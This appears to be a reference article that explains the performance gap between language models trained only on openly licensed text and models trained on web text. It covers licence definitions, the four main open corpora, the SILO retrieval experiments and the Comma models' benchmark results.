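# The performance gap of language models trained only on openly licensed text

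## What counts as openly licensed text, and how is the gap measured?

Most large language models learn from web text that developers collected without regard to who owns it. A few research groups instead train models only on openly licensed text, meaning text whose owner lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. They also count text in the public domain, which no copyright covers. These models often do worse than models trained on unrestricted web text. This difference is the performance gap, and its size depends heavily on what one compares.

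A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable values, usually billions of them, called parameters. In pretraining, the main stage of training, the model tries to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, or corpus. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Researchers measure both corpora and training runs in tokens. The latest publicly documented models of 2025 were each trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens, according to *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025), and the web is the obvious place to find that much text.

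In *written evidence (LLM0113)* (2024), dated 5 December 2023, OpenAI told a UK House of Lords committee that training the leading models of the day without copyrighted material "would be impossible". The company argued that copyright covers nearly every kind of human expression, including forum posts and scraps of code. Training only on public-domain books and drawings from more than a century ago "might yield an interesting experiment", it wrote, but wouldn't meet people's needs.

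This argument skips a category. The authors of a Wikipedia article own the copyright in it, but they have licensed it for anyone to reuse, so a developer who trains on it is using copyrighted material with permission. OpenAI's sentence could be literally true and still leave open whether developers need *unlicensed* material. (OpenAI also listed government documents among the things copyright covers. In the United States, works of the federal government generally have none.)

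In *Releasing the largest multilingual open pretraining dataset* (2024), the French startup Pleias presented its Common Corpus as a refutation of the claim. But testing the more interesting version of the claim requires training a model on an open corpus and measuring how well it performs. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) set out to do that in *The Common Pile v0.1*. They note that lawsuits against developers could carry damages in the billions of dollars, and that legal complaints have already forced public training sets offline. If the gap is small, developers can avoid most of these problems with little loss of performance. The issue also remains political, and the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *AI, copyright and the creative industries* in March 2026.

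### Which licenses are open

A work can be in the public domain if its copyright expired, the law never granted one, or the owner waived it, typically with a Creative Commons tool called CC0. *The Common Pile v0.1*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group that helped build that corpus, stresses that the public domain is a legal status and not a license. Often no document proves that a work has this status, which also varies by country. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) warn that some of the old books on Project Gutenberg are in the public domain in the United States but may still be under copyright elsewhere.

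Other works have an owner, whose license sets the terms:

- CC BY, the Creative Commons attribution license, allows any reuse as long as the user credits the author.
- CC BY-SA adds a "share-alike" condition: anyone who publishes an adapted version has to put it under the same license. Wikipedia and Stack Exchange use this one.
- Permissive software licenses such as MIT, Apache and BSD let people reuse code freely if they meet a few basic conditions, such as keeping a copy of the license with it.

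Kandpal and colleagues use the Open Definition, a standard from the Open Knowledge Foundation, to decide which text counts as openly licensed. Version 2.1 requires a license to allow use, redistribution and modification for any purpose. A license may still require attribution or share-alike, so CC BY and CC BY-SA qualify. Creative Commons licenses with a non-commercial (NC) condition fail because they restrict the purpose of use, and those with a no-derivatives (ND) condition fail because they restrict modification.

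According to EleutherAI, no widely used license mentions AI, so the builders of open corpora rely on broad wording about "all media and formats". It is unclear what the requirement to credit authors means for a model. Crediting authors when republishing their text is easy, but tracing a model's sentence back to the documents that influenced it is an open research problem. Min and colleagues therefore kept attribution-licensed text out of their main experiments. In *The KL3M Data Project*, Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025) accept CC BY only where they can reasonably satisfy the credit requirement, for instance by crediting a single body such as the European Union. They exclude CC BY-SA entirely because, on their reading, it would require any model trained on such text to carry the same license. Kandpal and colleagues accept both licenses, as do Langlais and colleagues.

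This dispute affects a lot of text. Attribution-licensed text makes up about 129 billion of the 228 billion tokens in Min and colleagues' Open License Corpus, including all of Wikipedia and nearly all of the scientific writing. Without the attribution-licensed text, about 100 billion tokens remain, 59% of which are code.

Open licensing is also different from honoring opt-outs. Website owners can tell AI crawlers to stay away, and OpenAI's evidence cites the company's own mechanism for this. But a corpus that honors opt-outs still consists mostly of copyrighted text, because it leaves out only the owners who objected, and the others haven't granted a license by not objecting. Langlais and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2024 website terms restricted crawling for 45% of C4, a popular web corpus, but the lack of such a restriction doesn't make the other 55% openly licensed. Paying for text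 doesn't make it open either. A deal like the one OpenAI already had with the Associated Press in 2023 gives permission to one buyer and leaves the text closed to everyone else. Results from models trained in either of these ways therefore don't show how well a model can perform when trained on open text alone.

### When the label is wrong

License laundering occurs when someone redistributes a copyrighted work under an open license without owning the copyright. For example, a user might upload somebody else's lecture to YouTube and mark it CC BY. The label is invalid, but a program that collects transcripts by label will still include the lecture.

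Kandpal and colleagues dropped whole sources whose license labels they didn't trust, including OpenAlex (a catalogue of scientific papers), YouTube Commons and a Hacker News dataset. They picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand. For web pages, they searched for Creative Commons markers and then checked the 1,000 largest domains manually, because a marker might apply only to one photo on a page that isn't otherwise openly licensed.

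The other builders were less strict. Common Corpus contains both OpenAlex papers and YouTube Commons, and the Open License Corpus contains Hacker News conversations under a software license that, according to Kandpal and colleagues, doesn't cover them. Bommarito and colleagues report that a cursory look at Common Corpus found a significant quantity of copyrighted or restrictively licensed material. They give no count, so it's hard to know how much this matters, but closed text in an open corpus will, if anything, make the gap look smaller than it is.

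A dataset can carry an open license even when the documents in it do not. FineWeb, a carefully filtered web corpus that often serves as the standard to beat, is released under the open ODC-By license. This license covers the compilation but not the individual documents, whose authors keep their copyright. FineWeb therefore still counts as unrestricted web text, meaning text collected without regard to its license, even though anyone may download and reuse the dataset.

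Openly licensed corpora differ on whether to include synthetic text, which a language model wrote or rewrote. Kandpal and colleagues avoid it because nobody has established whether a person can put an open license on the output of a model that learned from unlicensed text. A later corpus, MixtureVitae, includes it. The line between synthetic and original text can also be unclear. Langlais and colleagues repaired badly scanned books with a correction model based on Meta's Llama 3 8B, and they acknowledge that it can end up rewriting the text on highly damaged pages.

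### Four open corpora

Four corpora come up again and again in this research. The sizes in terabytes (TB) are those that Kandpal and colleagues give.

| Corpus | Size | Main sources | Admission rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open License Corpus (2023) | 228 billion tokens; 0.85 TB | Scientific text (31%), code (26%), Wikipedia (16%), legal text (12%), conversation (12%) | Public domain, permissive software licenses, CC BY and CC BY-SA, in separate tiers so that users can drop some |
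| KL3M (2025) | About 1.35 trillion tokens; about 3 TB | Company filings to the US securities regulator (72%), US government and court documents, patents, EU law | Mostly public domain; CC BY in a few cases; CC BY-SA refused, and Wikipedia with it |
| Common Corpus (2024) | 2.0 to 2.3 trillion tokens, depending on the release; about 7.4 TB | Old books and newspapers (46%), government and financial documents, code, scientific papers; many languages | Public domain, CC BY, CC BY-SA and permissive software licenses; OpenAlex's license labels accepted |
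| Common Pile v0.1 (2025) | 7.6 TB | 30 sources, including code, patents, papers, government documents, books, wikis, forums and video transcripts | Any license that meets the Open Definition; synthetic text and sources with doubtful labels refused |

Of KL3M's 1,348 billion tokens, 975 billion come from filings that companies wrote and sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission, so Kandpal and colleagues' description of it as almost exclusively government documents is misleading by token count. Bommarito and colleagues include these filings because they argue that securities law and the filing system's terms give the public sufficient rights. They extrapolated the total from a sample, and the snapshot they prepared for training holds 580 billion tokens. The project's code page, ALEA Institute's *KL3M Training Data*, still lists the 132 million documents reported in the 2025 paper and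 a snapshot from March of that year, so KL3M doesn't seem to have grown much since.

Published sizes for Common Corpus differ. Willison (2024) reproduced the breakdown of the November 2024 release, which had 2.003 trillion tokens, 927 billion of them from public-domain books, newspapers and Wikisource. The 2025 paper gives 1.999 trillion. Techdirt's *An Open Training Set For AI Goes Global* describes an update with more than 2.267 trillion, the largest figure so far.

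Token counts for different corpora are only roughly comparable, because teams use different tokenizers. The KL3M team's tokenizer, for example, is about 30 to 40% more efficient than GPT-2's. Size in bytes can also mislead. Common Corpus and the Common Pile are almost the same size, but Common Corpus covers many languages and contains far less English, the language of most of the tests.

### Three ways to measure the gap

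The cheapest measure is perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts a text it hasn't seen. For a text of *N* tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of exactly 10.

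The measured gap depends on which texts researchers test. Min and colleagues measured perplexity on 14 kinds of text, and their model, SILO, was competitive on the kinds its corpus covered and fell short on the others. The same two models would therefore show a small gap when averaged over mostly legal text and code, but a large one when averaged over news and emails. Perplexities per token are also not directly comparable between models with different tokenizers, and better next-token prediction doesn't translate in any simple way into right answers.

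Researchers measure how often a model gets things right with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known solutions. The score is usually the percentage of correct answers. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a model that only guesses still scores about 25% when there are four options and 50% when there are two. On XStoryCloze, where the model picks one of two endings to a story, Langlais and colleagues report 52.6% for their 1.2-billion-parameter open model and 59.4% for Google's Gemma 3 1B. The scores are only about 7 points apart, but the open model is 2.6 points above the guessing score and Gemma is 9.4 points above it, so the open model has learned just over a quarter as much of whatever the test measures. Similar scores near 50% also don't show that two models are equally capable, since both could be mostly guessing. Scores vary by chance too, with a standard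 error of about 1.6 points for a score near 50% on 1,000 questions.

A budget-matched comparison benchmarks finished models with about the same number of parameters and training tokens. Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens from the Common Pile and the other on 2 trillion. The 1-trillion-token model beat web-trained models of the same size and budget, such as Meta's Llama 1 7B, on more than half of the benchmarks.

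A budget-matched comparison tests models that people might actually use, but those models differ in more than their data. The web-trained models date from 2023 and 2024, while the Comma team could draw on later practice in 2025. The team finished training on selected high-quality sources and averaged ten late versions of the model into one. Some of Comma's score presumably comes from these training methods, and the comparison can't show how much. Equal token counts can also include different amounts of distinct text. To reach 2 trillion tokens, Kandpal and colleagues trained on some sources up to 16 times.

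A same-recipe comparison removes most of this by training models identically on different datasets. Kandpal and colleagues did it with models of 1.7 billion parameters and 28 billion tokens each, on a filtered and reweighted version of the Common Pile, the three other open corpora, and three corpora of mostly unlicensed text, FineWeb among them. Any large difference in score should then come from the data. (Even here the recipe isn't quite neutral, since they took nearly all of their settings from the team that built FineWeb.)

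This is the cleanest of the three designs, but the models have so far been small. A run of 28 billion tokens is less than a thousandth of the 36 trillion used to train Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and it can't show what happens when a long training run has used up the good open text and has to repeat it. Small models also score close to chance on hard benchmarks, so even a real difference in the data may not show up in their scores. Kandpal and colleagues therefore chose "early signal" tasks, which pick up differences at small scale. Those tasks cover common sense and general knowledge but not code, which makes up a significant part of the Common Pile data.

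## What did SILO find, and which missing text explains it?

In their August 2023 paper on SILO, Min and colleagues made the first careful measurement of the gap. They trained three 1.3-billion-parameter models on successively larger parts of the Open License Corpus. The first model was trained only on public-domain text, which came to 31 billion tokens, 86% of them from legal texts. The second was also trained on text under permissive software licenses, and the third on the whole corpus, including attribution-licensed text.

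They compared these models with EleutherAI's Pythia-1.4B, which is about the same size. EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile, a corpus of about 332 billion tokens that it had assembled without selecting for license. All four models use the same tokenizer, so their perplexities per token are comparable. The table gives results for nine of the 14 kinds of text, with averages over all 14.

| Test text | Public domain only | Plus software licenses | Plus attribution licenses | Pythia |
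|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 5.3 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Old books (Project Gutenberg) | 15.2 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 13.1 |
| Code (GitHub) | 13.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia | 28.9 | 20.3 | 11.3 | 9.1 |
| Clinical notes | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.5 | 13.1 |
| Mostly copyrighted books (Books3) | 27.2 | 19.3 | 18.6 | 12.6 |
| News | 34.0 | 23.3 | 21.2 | 12.0 |
| Amazon reviews | 81.1 | 34.8 | 37.0 | 22.9 |
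| Enron emails | 18.6 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 6.9 |
| Average of all 14 | 29.1 | 17.3 | 16.0 | 11.4 |

The public-domain model trained on 60 billion tokens, compared with 250 and 350 billion for the other two, so shorter training may explain some of its deficit. Its average also depends heavily on the 81.1 on Amazon reviews.

### Court opinions and news

The open models were about level with Pythia on court opinions, and the public-domain model was slightly ahead. On news, even the widest model was far behind. Because perplexity is an exponential, the logarithm of a ratio of perplexities gives the difference in average error per token. For news this is

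$$\ln\frac{21.2}{12.0} \approx 0.57 \text{ nats per token}$$

where a nat is the unit of error when one uses natural logarithms. Put another way, Pythia typically gave the token that actually came next about 1.8 times as much probability as the open model did. The same calculation gives 0.15 nats for court opinions and 0.67 for emails. Over all 14 kinds of text, the mean difference between the widest model and Pythia is about 0.31 nats.

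The most obvious possible cause of the gap is the makeup of the corpus, which has 27 billion tokens of legal text and 0.2 billion of news. To test this, Min and colleagues searched each part of the corpus for the words and two-word sequences in each kind of test text, ignoring very common words, and recorded the overlap with the most similar part. For the corpus without attribution-licensed text, the overlap was 35% for court opinions and 33% for old books, but only 11% for news and 6% for emails. Across the test texts, the correlation between overlap and the relative gap to Pythia was -0.72, so the gap tended to be larger where the overlap was smaller.

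The correlation suggests that the models do badly on subjects and styles that their corpus mostly lacks. If open text were simply worse training material, we would expect a similar gap everywhere. The analysis can't separate subject from style, because shared words can reflect either. It also has only a handful of data points, and a correlation of this size accounts for only about half of the variation in the gap.

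Other results in the paper support the coverage explanation. Adding the attribution-licensed text, which includes Wikipedia, cut perplexity on Wikipedia from 20.3 to 11.3, but perplexity on emails and Amazon reviews got slightly worse. The code results are also telling. Most of the GitHub test code does *not* have a permissive license, yet the models that had trained on permissively licensed code came close to Pythia on it, presumably because code looks much the same under any license. Closed text therefore doesn't have to be a problem if there is enough open text like it. For news, emails and product reviews there mostly isn't. (Kandpal and colleagues' Comma models, two years later, were weak on everyday commonsense tasks, which fits this.)

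But the amount of text matters too. When Min and colleagues removed all the source code from the middle corpus, leaving 41 billion tokens, perplexity rose from 21.3 to 28.8 on a separate sample of news and from 24.2 to 36.4 on philosophy papers. Code has little in common with philosophy, so they attribute this mainly to the smaller corpus. When they tripled the weight of the rarest sources, average perplexity on nine kinds of unfamiliar text fell only from 19.7 to 19.6.

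Many of the test texts, including the Enron emails, come from collections in the Pile, so Pythia had trained on other documents from the same sources. This overlap accounts for part of the measured gap. A web-trained model without those emails would presumably do worse on them. The news articles come from a separate collection, so the overlap explains less of the 0.57 nats.

The gap also appears in text classification. Min and colleagues tested the middle model on ten datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. It averaged 57.0%, compared with Pythia's 70.8%. On one set of film reviews, Pythia scored 79.7% and the middle model scored 57.1%, little better than guessing, which gives about 50%.

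### Looking up restricted text

Min and colleagues' remedy was to keep restricted text out of the model's parameters and let the model look it up while running. They borrowed the main method from Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*. It needs no further training:

1. A program runs the trained model once over a collection of text, called the datastore. At every position, the model turns the preceding passage into a vector (a list of numbers), and the program saves this vector along with the token that came next.
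2. When the model has to predict a new token, it turns the current passage into a vector in the same way. The program then finds the saved vectors that are closest to it, often thousands of them.
3. Each of these neighbors adds weight to the token that followed it, and closer neighbors add more. Scaling the weights to sum to one gives a second prediction.
4. The program blends the two predictions.

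In symbols, let *x* be the current passage, *f*(*x*) its vector, and *N* the set of neighbors, each with a saved vector *k* and next token *v*. If *d* is the distance between two vectors, the neighbors' prediction for token *y* is

$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\sum_{(k_i,v_i)\in N}\mathbf{1}[y=v_i]\;e^{-d(k_i,\,f(x))}$$

and the final prediction is

$$p(y\mid x)=\lambda\,p_{\text{kNN}}(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y\mid x)$$

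where λ is the weight on the neighbors. (Min and colleagues write the formula with λ on the model instead.) Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 0.1, the neighbors give it 0.6, and λ is 0.25. The blend gives it 0.225, and the error on that token falls from 2.30 to 1.49 nats.

Khandelwal and colleagues had already shown that looking up text can stand in for training on it, at least on perplexity. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia that could look up 3 billion reached a perplexity of 13.7, while a model trained on all 3 billion got 15.2. Lookup was a weaker substitute when the subject changed. When they gave a Wikipedia-trained model a store of books, its perplexity on books fell from 34.8 to 20.5, still well above the 11.9 of a model trained on books.

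For SILO, Min and colleagues used the model without attribution-licensed text and tested it on eight kinds of text that its training corpus covered poorly or only in part. They built a separate store of up to about a billion tokens for each. The average perplexity fell from 19.0 to 12.0, against 11.3 for Pythia, so the share of the gap that the stores closed was

$$\frac{19.0-12.0}{19.0-11.3}=\frac{7.0}{7.7}\approx 91\%$$

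This is the paper's headline figure of 90%, but it is an average, and the results varied a lot between kinds of text. With a store, SILO beat Pythia on news (8.0 against 12.0), emails and clinical notes, but on Books3 the store closed only 28% of the gap. A simpler method, in which a program finds the most similar stored passage and puts it in front of the model's input, closed 27% of the gap on average.

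The 91% relied on stores that held text from the same collection as the test. The news store held news articles and the email store held Enron emails. Most of the stored text was copyrighted or private, so the 91% doesn't measure what open text alone can do. An experiment with the seven Harry Potter novels shows how much the similarity between store and test matters. Without a store, SILO's average perplexity on the novels was 17.4. A store with a billion tokens of other books lowered it to 16.5, and adding the six novels not being tested lowered it to 12.9, so the Harry Potter novels accounted for about 80% of the improvement.

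The comparison also favors SILO, because only SILO got a store. Pythia improves with one too, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that it outperforms SILO when both have one. In their results for the simpler method on news, retrieval lowered SILO's perplexity from 21.3 to 14.8 and Pythia's from 10.9 to 8.2, so the difference between the models shrank only from about 0.67 to 0.59 nats. With the nearest-neighbor method, however, SILO gains faster than Pythia as the store grows, so it may catch up somewhat more.

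It's also doubtful that lowering perplexity with a store brings the abilities that usually come with lower perplexity. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) added stores to three web-trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A store of Wikipedia and other text lowered Llama 2 7B's perplexity on Wikipedia from 10.6 to 9.7, but its score on grade-school math problems fell from 14.8% to 12.1%, and it did no better on questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. The stores helped somewhat on simple classification, which was the only kind of task on which Min and colleagues tested SILO. SILO's average score rose from 57.0% to 71.1% with a store, but this doesn't show that a store would improve its reasoning or knowledge.

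The method is also slow. On Min and colleagues' hardware, which had unusually slow disks, the plain model processed about 1,800 tokens per second, and adding a store of 410 million tokens cut that to 32. A store also doesn't settle the legal question, since SILO can still copy from it and its operator may still need permission. The store's main legal advantage is that an owner can have a work deleted at any time. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes another way to get this advantage, in which data owners train separate parts of a model on their own closed text and users can leave out any part.

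### Removing protected text from a web corpus

Two later projects instead started with a corpus that included protected text and tested how much particular parts of it contributed.

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, started with FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb. They removed every site that, as of January 2025, disallowed any of a list of AI crawlers, which reduced the number of tokens by 8%. They then used the same recipe to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of each version. Over ten general benchmarks, the model trained without the opted-out sites averaged 42.8% and the model trained with them averaged 42.5%.

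The filtered model's lead is noise. It comes from a single test, Winogrande, on which the filtered model scored 57.5% and the unfiltered model 52.2%. On the other nine tests, the unfiltered model is ahead by about 0.3 points. Still, removing the opted-out sites clearly did little damage to general scores, and so did removing 1,158 news publishers as well, which gave an average of 42.6%.

One likely reason is that websites copy each other. Filtering reduced the share of documents that had a run of 50 words in common with a New York Times article from 0.354% to 0.267%, so about three-quarters of these matches remained on sites that hadn't opted out.

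Medicine was the exception. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of filtered text and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without nine blocked medical sites. Including the sites raised the score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical papers, from 61.4% to 63.0%, and the score on a set of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. These gains are small, and in a much shorter run the PubMedQA score fell slightly and the claims score rose by only 0.6 points. Some of the blocked text was openly licensed, so an open corpus could keep it. The medical sites include BioMed Central, an open-access publisher that uses CC BY, and the blocked science sites include Stack Exchange.

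The Norwegian government wanted evidence for a scheme to compensate authors, so the National Library and two universities set up the Mímir project. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. With rights holders' consent, the researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on a base corpus of 40 billion words and on an extended corpus that added books and newspapers under publishers' control. The base model's scores on nine skills summed to 414.0 and the extended model's to 441.8, a gain of 6.7%. When the researchers started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English, the gain almost disappeared (480.3 against 483.0).

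The extended corpus had 82 billion words, twice as many as the base. Both models trained for the same number of steps, so the base model went through its text about three times and the extended model about twice. About a third of the extra words were foreign-language text and code, added to keep the proportions steady, rather than restricted books or newspapers. The 6.7% therefore reflects both the value of protected text and the value of having more text.

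To separate the kinds of text, de la Rosa and colleagues trained the base model for 10,000 more steps on each of several subsets:

| Added text | Total score | Change from base |
|---|---|---|
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 441.0 | +6.5% |
| Newspapers | 440.4 | +6.4% |
| All books | 427.3 | +3.2% |
| Translated books | 409.5 | -1.1% |
| Fiction | 408.2 | -1.4% |

No model was trained for another 10,000 steps on the base corpus alone, so some of the gains may come from the extra training. Comparing the subsets with each other is safer, and in that comparison newspapers scored higher than books and fiction scored lowest. This ranking depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. All of the net gain from newspapers came from two skills, Norwegian language (38.3 to 58.2) and translation (41.6 to 52.9), while world knowledge barely changed. Fiction gave the best score for varied and readable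 writing, and de la Rosa and colleagues note that they had no tests of creative writing or plot comprehension.

Both projects estimate the value of certain publishers' text to a developer who already has the rest of the web. Neither measured the open-license gap, because even the corpora without those publishers' text contained large amounts of closed text. Fan and colleagues' filtered corpus still had 92% of FineWeb-Edu, most of it under copyright. In Mímir, web crawls supplied about 28 billion of the base corpus's 40 billion words.

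This is probably why news seems so important in SILO and so unimportant in Fan and colleagues' experiment. A model trained without news publishers' text can still learn about events, and how people write about them, from blogs and reposted articles. SILO's corpus had very little news, blog writing or reposted articles. On this evidence, the missing text that matters most is ordinary modern prose in general. No single group of publishers seems essential, except possibly medical ones.

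## How do finished open-license models compare with web-trained ones?

SILO was too small to show what a more practical model could do with openly licensed text. The 7-billion-parameter Comma models from Kandpal and colleagues are a better test. Their average scores are close to those of web-trained models that used similar amounts of compute, but much of this is due to their results on programming tests. They are clearly behind on everyday common sense, and models trained on far more text beat them by a wide margin.

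### Building Comma

Filtering reduced the Common Pile from 7,558 GB of raw text to 1,838 GB. Automated filters removed badly scanned pages, toxic text, most text in languages other than English, and near-duplicate documents. Most of the removed text was code. The team kept 15 programming languages and, within those, favored well-documented or educational files. This cut the main code collection from 4,775 GB to 260 GB.

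The sources vary a lot in quality, so the team set each one's share of the training data by hand instead of mixing them in proportion to their size. For each sufficiently large source, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 28 billion tokens from that source alone and tested it on common sense and general knowledge. They gave more weight to the sources whose models did well. The best sources and the small ones, which the team assumed were good, each appeared six times in a trillion tokens of training.

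This changed the mixture a lot. Patents were 36% of the filtered text but only 4% of the training tokens. One collection of scientific papers went from 10% to 27%. Openly licensed news came to just 0.04% of training, even after six repetitions. (The trial runs used eight of the 11 tests on which the team later scored Comma, which may favor it slightly, although developers of web-trained models also tune on public benchmarks.)

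Training for Comma-1T ended with about 38 billion tokens of selected text, mainly code, open-access books, Wikipedia and other Wikimedia sites, Stack Exchange, scientific papers and web pages. Comma-2T trained on the same two mixtures for twice as long.

### The averages, with and without code

The table compares the Comma models with models with matched budgets and with Qwen3 8B, which had a much larger budget. Kandpal and colleagues published the averages over all 11 benchmarks. The last column is this reference's calculation from their individual benchmark scores.

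| Model | Training tokens | All 11 tests | Without the two code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Comma-1T** | 1 trillion | **54.7** | **58.9** |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | 54.5 | 59.8 |
| MPT | 1 trillion | 54.3 | 59.7 |
| StableLM | 1 trillion | 54.0 | 59.9 |
| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 59.9 |
| RedPajama-INCITE | 1 trillion | 48.6 | 56.4 |
| **Comma-2T** | 2 trillion | **57.4** | **60.6** |
| DeepSeekLLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 62.2 |
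| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 62.1 |
| OLMo Twin | 2 trillion | 51.6 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 69.1 |

Comma-1T has the highest average in its group across all 11 tests, but its 0.2-point lead over OpenLLaMA is too small to be meaningful. Without the code tests, it drops to fifth of six. Comma-2T averages 1.6 points more than Llama 2 across all the tests, but 1.5 points less when the code tests are excluded.

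Small differences in training also matter at this scale. Averaging the late checkpoints of Comma-1T added 1.1 points to its score. Without averaging, the model scored 53.6, which would put it below OpenLLaMA, MPT and StableLM.

The claim that Comma-1T wins on more than half of the benchmarks holds against the three web-trained models in the paper's main chart, all of which it beats on six of 11 tests. But StableLM, which appears only in the appendix, did better than Comma-1T on one of those six, so Comma-1T beats all five rivals on only five tests.

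### Where Comma is strong and weak

The individual scores differ much more than the averages do:

| Test | Comma-1T | Llama 1 | Comma-2T | Llama 2 | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 36.5 | 19.9 | 44.2 | 26.1 | 94.5 |
| MBPP (code) | 35.5 | 27.9 | 41.5 | 28.5 | 67.5 |
| MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 42.4 | 34.8 | 49.8 | 45.8 | 77.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 52.8 | 44.5 | 45.8 | 48.5 | 57.2 |
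| PIQA (physical common sense) | 70.8 | 77.2 | 72.5 | 76.7 | 78.2 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 62.6 | 76.2 | 64.4 | 76.2 | 77.0 |

In the code tests, the model writes short programs, and a problem counts as solved if any of ten attempts works. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description, often of an everyday activity. Guessing would score 25%, and Comma-1T and Llama 1 score 37.6 and 51.2 points above that, respectively.

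This pattern matches the contents of the Common Pile, which has a lot of scientific writing and code but, as Kandpal and colleagues note, very little text from personal blogs or about hobbies and sports. They cite research showing that such text affects HellaSwag scores the most.

A comparison meant to help someone choose a model should include code, since programming is one of the main uses of language models. Leaving code out makes more sense when measuring how much performance a model loses by training only on openly licensed text. Developers who also train on closed text can use the same permissively licensed code, so a lead in code can't be an advantage of using *only* open text. It more likely reflects how much code each team chose to include. DeepSeekLLM, a web-trained model, roughly matched Comma-2T on code, scoring 43.1 on HumanEval and 43.8 on MBPP.

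One could equally leave out Comma's two worst tests, HellaSwag and PIQA. With the code tests kept in, Comma-1T then beats Llama 1 by 52.1 to 48.2. Without the two code tests as well, Comma-1T still leads by 56.6 to 55.1, and Comma-2T is about level with Llama 2 (58.4 against 58.0). HellaSwag and PIQA therefore account for Comma's whole deficit to the Llama models outside code.

Comma and the Llama models have headline averages that are on par, but this depends on the mix of tests. Comma leads by a large margin on two tests and trails by a large margin on two others, and these differences roughly cancel out.

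### Newer models and the supply of open text

Qwen3 8B, from April 2025, is newer than the models that match Comma's training budget, and it scored 13.9 points higher than Comma-2T. Kandpal and colleagues include it only as a point of reference, because its training budget was 18 times Comma's, too large for a reliable comparison. That is reasonable for judging the data, but someone who needs a model can choose Qwen3 or something newer, so for them the practical gap is at least this large.

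About two-thirds of the difference between Qwen3 and Comma-2T comes from HumanEval, MBPP and MMLU, the same tests on which Comma-2T beat Llama 2, so Comma is strong on them only by the standards of 2023. By contrast, Qwen3 is only 0.8 points ahead of Llama 2 on HellaSwag and 1.5 points ahead on PIQA, despite training on 18 times as many tokens. Doubling Comma's training raised its scores on these two tests by less than 2 points. Longer training on the same open text therefore seems unlikely to close the gap on these tests, but adding the missing kinds of text might.

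Could an open-license model train for as long as Qwen3 did? Not without an enormous amount of repetition. At about 4 bytes per token, the filtered Common Pile holds

$$\frac{1{,}838\ \text{billion bytes}}{4\ \text{bytes per token}}\approx 460\ \text{billion distinct tokens}$$

and reaching 36 trillion would take 78 passes through all of it. Comma-1T saw even less distinct text, about 316 billion tokens, because the team used only a quarter of four large sources, including the patents. For Comma-2T, some small sources appeared 12 times in the main stage and four times in the final one, which gives the 16 passes that the paper reports.

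Kandpal and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that so much repetition brings diminishing returns. Comma's average score still rose by 2.7 points between the two models, compared with 2.4 points between Llama 1 and Llama 2, but its score on ARC-Challenge fell from 52.8 to 45.8. The two Comma runs also used different batch sizes and learning rates, so it's hard to isolate the effect of repetition.

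The team replies that Comma-2T is probably not the best 2-trillion-token model one could train on the Common Pile, since they reused a mixture designed for 1 trillion tokens. A mixture designed for the longer run would likely do better, but there is a limit to how much it could help. Even if every source appeared equally often, training on 2 trillion tokens would take more than four passes through the filtered text, and many of those tokens would be patents. Looser filters would provide more text, but most of what the filters removed was code, which would help Comma least.

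The supply of open text is growing, however. Kandpal and colleagues found that, among sources with reliable dates, about half of the Common Pile, around 3.8 TB, dates from 2020 or later. This suggests that the amount of open text doubles roughly every five years. At that rate, the filtered corpus would take about three decades to reach 36 trillion tokens. This extrapolation is crude, and since code makes up 63% of the raw corpus, the supply of ordinary prose may be growing more slowly.

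Other languages can add some text. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) presents the largest openly licensed German collection so far, with 155 billion tokens from 41 sources, about a third as many tokens as the filtered Common Pile. Langlais and colleagues write that even Common Corpus, which covers many languages, is only large enough to train small models.

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the usual amount of training data at between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens. The amount of distinct text Comma trained on is near the bottom of this range. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduced TinyComma, a later model trained on the Common Pile, with 1.8 billion parameters and 169.5 billion training tokens. It is smaller than the 7-billion-parameter Comma models and scores below them, so it doesn't show what a larger open-license model could do.

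### Pleias and KL3M

Pleias trained two models on Common Corpus, one with 350 million parameters and one with 1.2 billion. Langlais and colleagues ran three tests on them in many languages and conclude that they perform comparably to other models of their size, but the larger model's results are more mixed than that. Every question in the tests has two options, so guessing gives 50%.

| Test | Pleias 1.2B | Gemma 3 1B | OLMo 1B |
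|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBLiMP (grammar) | 79.7 | 79.9 | 69.9 |
| XStoryCloze (story endings) | 52.6 | 59.4 | 51.7 |
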